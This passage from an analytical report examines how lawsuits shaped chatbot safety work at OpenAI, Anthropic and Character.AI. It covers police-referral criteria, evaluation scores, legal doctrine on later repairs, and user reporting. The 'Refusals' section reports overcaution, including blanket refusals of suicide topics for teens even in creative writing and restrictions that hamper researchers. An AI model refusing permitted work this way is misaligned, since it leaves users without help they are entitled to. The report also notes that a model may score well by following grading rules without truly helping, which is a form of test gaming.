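O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had since relaxed its criteria for calling the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today.

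By her account, OpenAI made this change "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. It apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Reviewing a few months of bans for violence would have taken little effort compared with the harm it might have prevented.

OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals.

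### OpenAI's tests of its own replies

OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians on its October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports two kinds of test. In one, software graded replies against OpenAI's written rules, using more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations on each subject. In the other, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's replies with the older GPT-4o's.

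| Subject | Acceptable to the software, August version | Acceptable to the software, October version | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Replies clinicians reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 677 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% | 507 |

The software's grades imply that the share of bad replies on psychosis and mania fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the update with a model that OpenAI considered worse than the August version. One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same rules to train and grade the model, so the model may have improved more at following the rules than at helping people.

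The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies, so even a model that scored perfectly against OpenAI's rules would give replies that some clinicians thought were bad.

Safety in long conversations matters most for cases like Adam Raine's, which involved months of chats. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number at first and a dangerous answer many messages later. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Yet OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a later update improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

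A rate of 95% cannot rise by half, so the later test must have been harder or measured something else. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk. OpenAI could resolve both problems by publishing the starting rates and running the same test on each new model.

### Outside tests

In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, sent the same 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's replies harmful, compared with 53% of GPT-5's. The gap of 11 replies is small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the version for software developers, and that the tests predated the October update. The result still conflicts with OpenAI's claim in August that GPT-5 was handling mental-health emergencies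 better than GPT-4o.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, replies about suicide and self-harm included hotline numbers less often after ChatGPT for Teens launched. A hotline number is one of the easiest safeguards to provide, though a reply without one can still improve in other ways.

Character.AI did better in a much less formal test. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that, in chats from 2025, the company's characters encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour in October 2026 and could not. The company had added safeguards by then, but one reporter's attempt is weak evidence that they work for a lonely teenager who talks to the same character for weeks.

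No published test appears to have measured whether fewer users came to harm after any of these changes.

### Did legal pressure cause the changes?

OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raine family sued. On the day of the suit, it wrote that it had planned to say more about users in crisis after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI had introduced reminders to take breaks in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The suit therefore seems to have sped up work OpenAI had already begun, although earlier press reports and Garcia's 2024 lawsuit may have prompted that work.

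If lawsuits guided OpenAI's work, its chatbot's replies should have improved most on the subjects of those lawsuits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on many subjects, and the failure rates below are calculated from its scores.

| Subject of the conversation | Failures, August version | Failures, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% | 7% |
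| Emotional reliance | 49% | 2% |
| Intent to self-harm | 13% | 7% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 22% | 9% |
| Threatening harassment | 35% | 29% |
| Extremism | 7% | 8% |

The two biggest improvements were on subjects central to the lawsuits, while harassment and extremism barely changed. But OpenAI had only recently begun testing for mental health and emotional reliance, so it may have had easier problems to fix there. Journalists were also covering the harms that families were suing over, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effect of bad publicity.

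Anthropic, which had not faced such suits, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.1, released less than four months before Opus 4.5, did so in 56%. Better models may explain much of that improvement. Anthropic also knew about the lawsuits against OpenAI and may have wanted to avoid similar ones, so the improvement does not show what a developer would do without any legal pressure.

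Google added extra restrictions when it opened its chatbot to teenagers in November 2023, almost a year before Garcia sued. Common Sense Media still rated the teenage version high-risk in 2025, so acting early did not guarantee good protections.

Italy is one of the few countries that offer a useful comparison. Its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages, and within about a month OpenAI began asking Italian users to confirm theirs. The legal order clearly caused that change, although a child can easily lie about their age. The Tumbler Ridge letter offers similar evidence, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police at the ministers' request.

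Some changes also made commercial sense. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI was then preparing to allow adult content. Identifying teenagers lets a company offer more to adults, so OpenAI might have built age prediction even if nobody had sued.

The two sides explain the changes differently. Meetali Jain, whose group represents bereaved families, told So that ChatGPT for Teens showed OpenAI was "feeling the mounting public pressure". In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Both could be partly right, because a company can care about its users and still act faster when it faces bad publicity.

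OpenAI also kept making the shared-responsibility argument while it improved the product. Its post *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes child safety online as something no company can "solve alone". The same post announces more frequent break reminders for teenagers, which appear without any action by parents.

### Why a firm can fix a product and deny fault

American federal courts usually bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, because defendants might otherwise delay the repairs. Suppose a child drowns in a hotel pool. If the family could use a new fence to prove that the hotel had been careless, the hotel's lawyers might advise it not to build one until after the trial, and another child could drown in the meantime.

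Plaintiffs can still mention a later repair for some other purposes. For example, if OpenAI claimed that it could not have estimated users' ages in early 2025, a family could point out that it was doing so by January 2026.

Companies that fix a product after an injury have weaker protection in California's state courts, where the Raine case is pending. In 1974 the state's highest court ruled in *Ault v. International Harvester* that plaintiffs may use later repairs as evidence when they sue under strict liability for a defective product. It reasoned that a mass producer would fix a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it alone would lead to more injuries, more lawsuits and a worse reputation. OpenAI has behaved roughly as the court predicted, launching parental controls while facing the Raine family's product liability claim, even though the family might be able to use them as evidence.

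The federal rule may not help OpenAI much in the Tumbler Ridge cases either. It covers only changes made after the injury, and OpenAI had apparently relaxed its criteria for calling the police by the time of the shooting. The victims could argue that OpenAI already knew its old criteria were too strict. They would still have to persuade the court that OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

A developer also has reasons unrelated to past injuries to make repairs. Any user could later sue, and a government can restrict a product it considers dangerous. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's rules for its models, lists keeping its "license to operate" among OpenAI's goals.

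### Refusals

Critics of liability worry that it will make chatbots too cautious, and to some extent it has. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns, and that this made it less useful to many users without such problems. In January 2026 the company promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "preachy" replies. Customers' complaints therefore protect somewhat against overcaution, though they are most likely to work for paying adults.

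Developers' tests suggest that some safeguards cause little overcaution. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without its safety notes. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its latest models refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm. Both companies have an interest in these results, and the reliability of a test of harmless requests depends on which requests it includes.

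Blanket rules block more legitimate uses. Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing. A 17-year-old who wants to write a story about a friend's suicide would have to find help elsewhere. The October 2026 limits on details of past attacks apply regardless of the user's age or purpose, so they also affect historians and people who work to prevent such attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that some of this information is available elsewhere online, which makes the limits less harmful to researchers but also less beneficial to the public.

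### Surveillance and false alarms

OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger, and trained staff read the ones it flags, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026). Other developers report users too. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after she told Claude about violent ideas and Anthropic reported her to the police, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The report may have saved lives if she was planning an attack, but it did her serious harm if she was only venting.

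Lawsuits push developers to report too many users to the police. Victims may sue a company that fails to report an attacker, but a company that sends police to an innocent user's door will rarely have to pay for the distress, so liability gives companies little reason to avoid false alarms.

OpenAI's referrals have been rare so far. It made 200 in three months, or roughly one for every 4.5 million of the more than 900 million weekly users it had in February 2026. The total does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be much more useful if it included how many referrals police found justified and how many attackers OpenAI missed.

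A legal duty to report can produce far more reports. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. That is about 300 times the quarterly rate of its police referrals over violence. A duty to report violent users would have a smaller effect, because child sexual abuse material is easier to recognise than a plan for an attack and probably more common. But it would probably still lead to many more referrals than companies make now.

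Police also ask OpenAI for users' conversations. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025. The number rose to 146 in the next six months. This growth may mostly reflect ChatGPT's popularity, but it gives users another reason to be careful about what they tell the chatbot.

For adults at risk of suicide, a safety feature that users set up themselves can be better than one that is on by default. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify in a crisis. An automatic alert could reach an abusive partner or an employer, and the user knows best whom to trust. The feature works best alongside crisis resources that everyone sees.

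### People who lose a chatbot that helped them

A chatbot can help people with mental illness. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating-disorder symptoms to use a therapy chatbot called Therabot or to join a waiting list. Those who used it improved more. But the researchers had built Therabot for this purpose and watched its conversations for signs of danger, so the trial does not show that ChatGPT or a Character.AI companion would help as much. Still, the result means that a developer could do harm by making its chatbot refuse every conversation about mental illness.

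Removing a product can also lead its most attached users to less safe alternatives. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model as its retirement approached. A homemade version may lack ChatGPT's crisis resources and the staff who review dangerous chats. Nobody knows how many people did this, or how many others were better off without GPT-4o.

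Character.AI is the clearest case of a chatbot company in serious financial trouble while facing such suits. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company blamed both legal and business problems. Chatbots are expensive to run, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' filing in the case put the company's monthly users at more than 20 million.

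Bankruptcy could also undo some of the safety changes. A buyer can sometimes acquire a bankrupt company's product without its old debts, and might want to win teenagers back. Forty attorneys general have asked the court to protect children and users' data in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). The court could make the ban on open-ended chat for minors a condition of the sale, which would bind even a buyer who had never faced the families' lawsuits.
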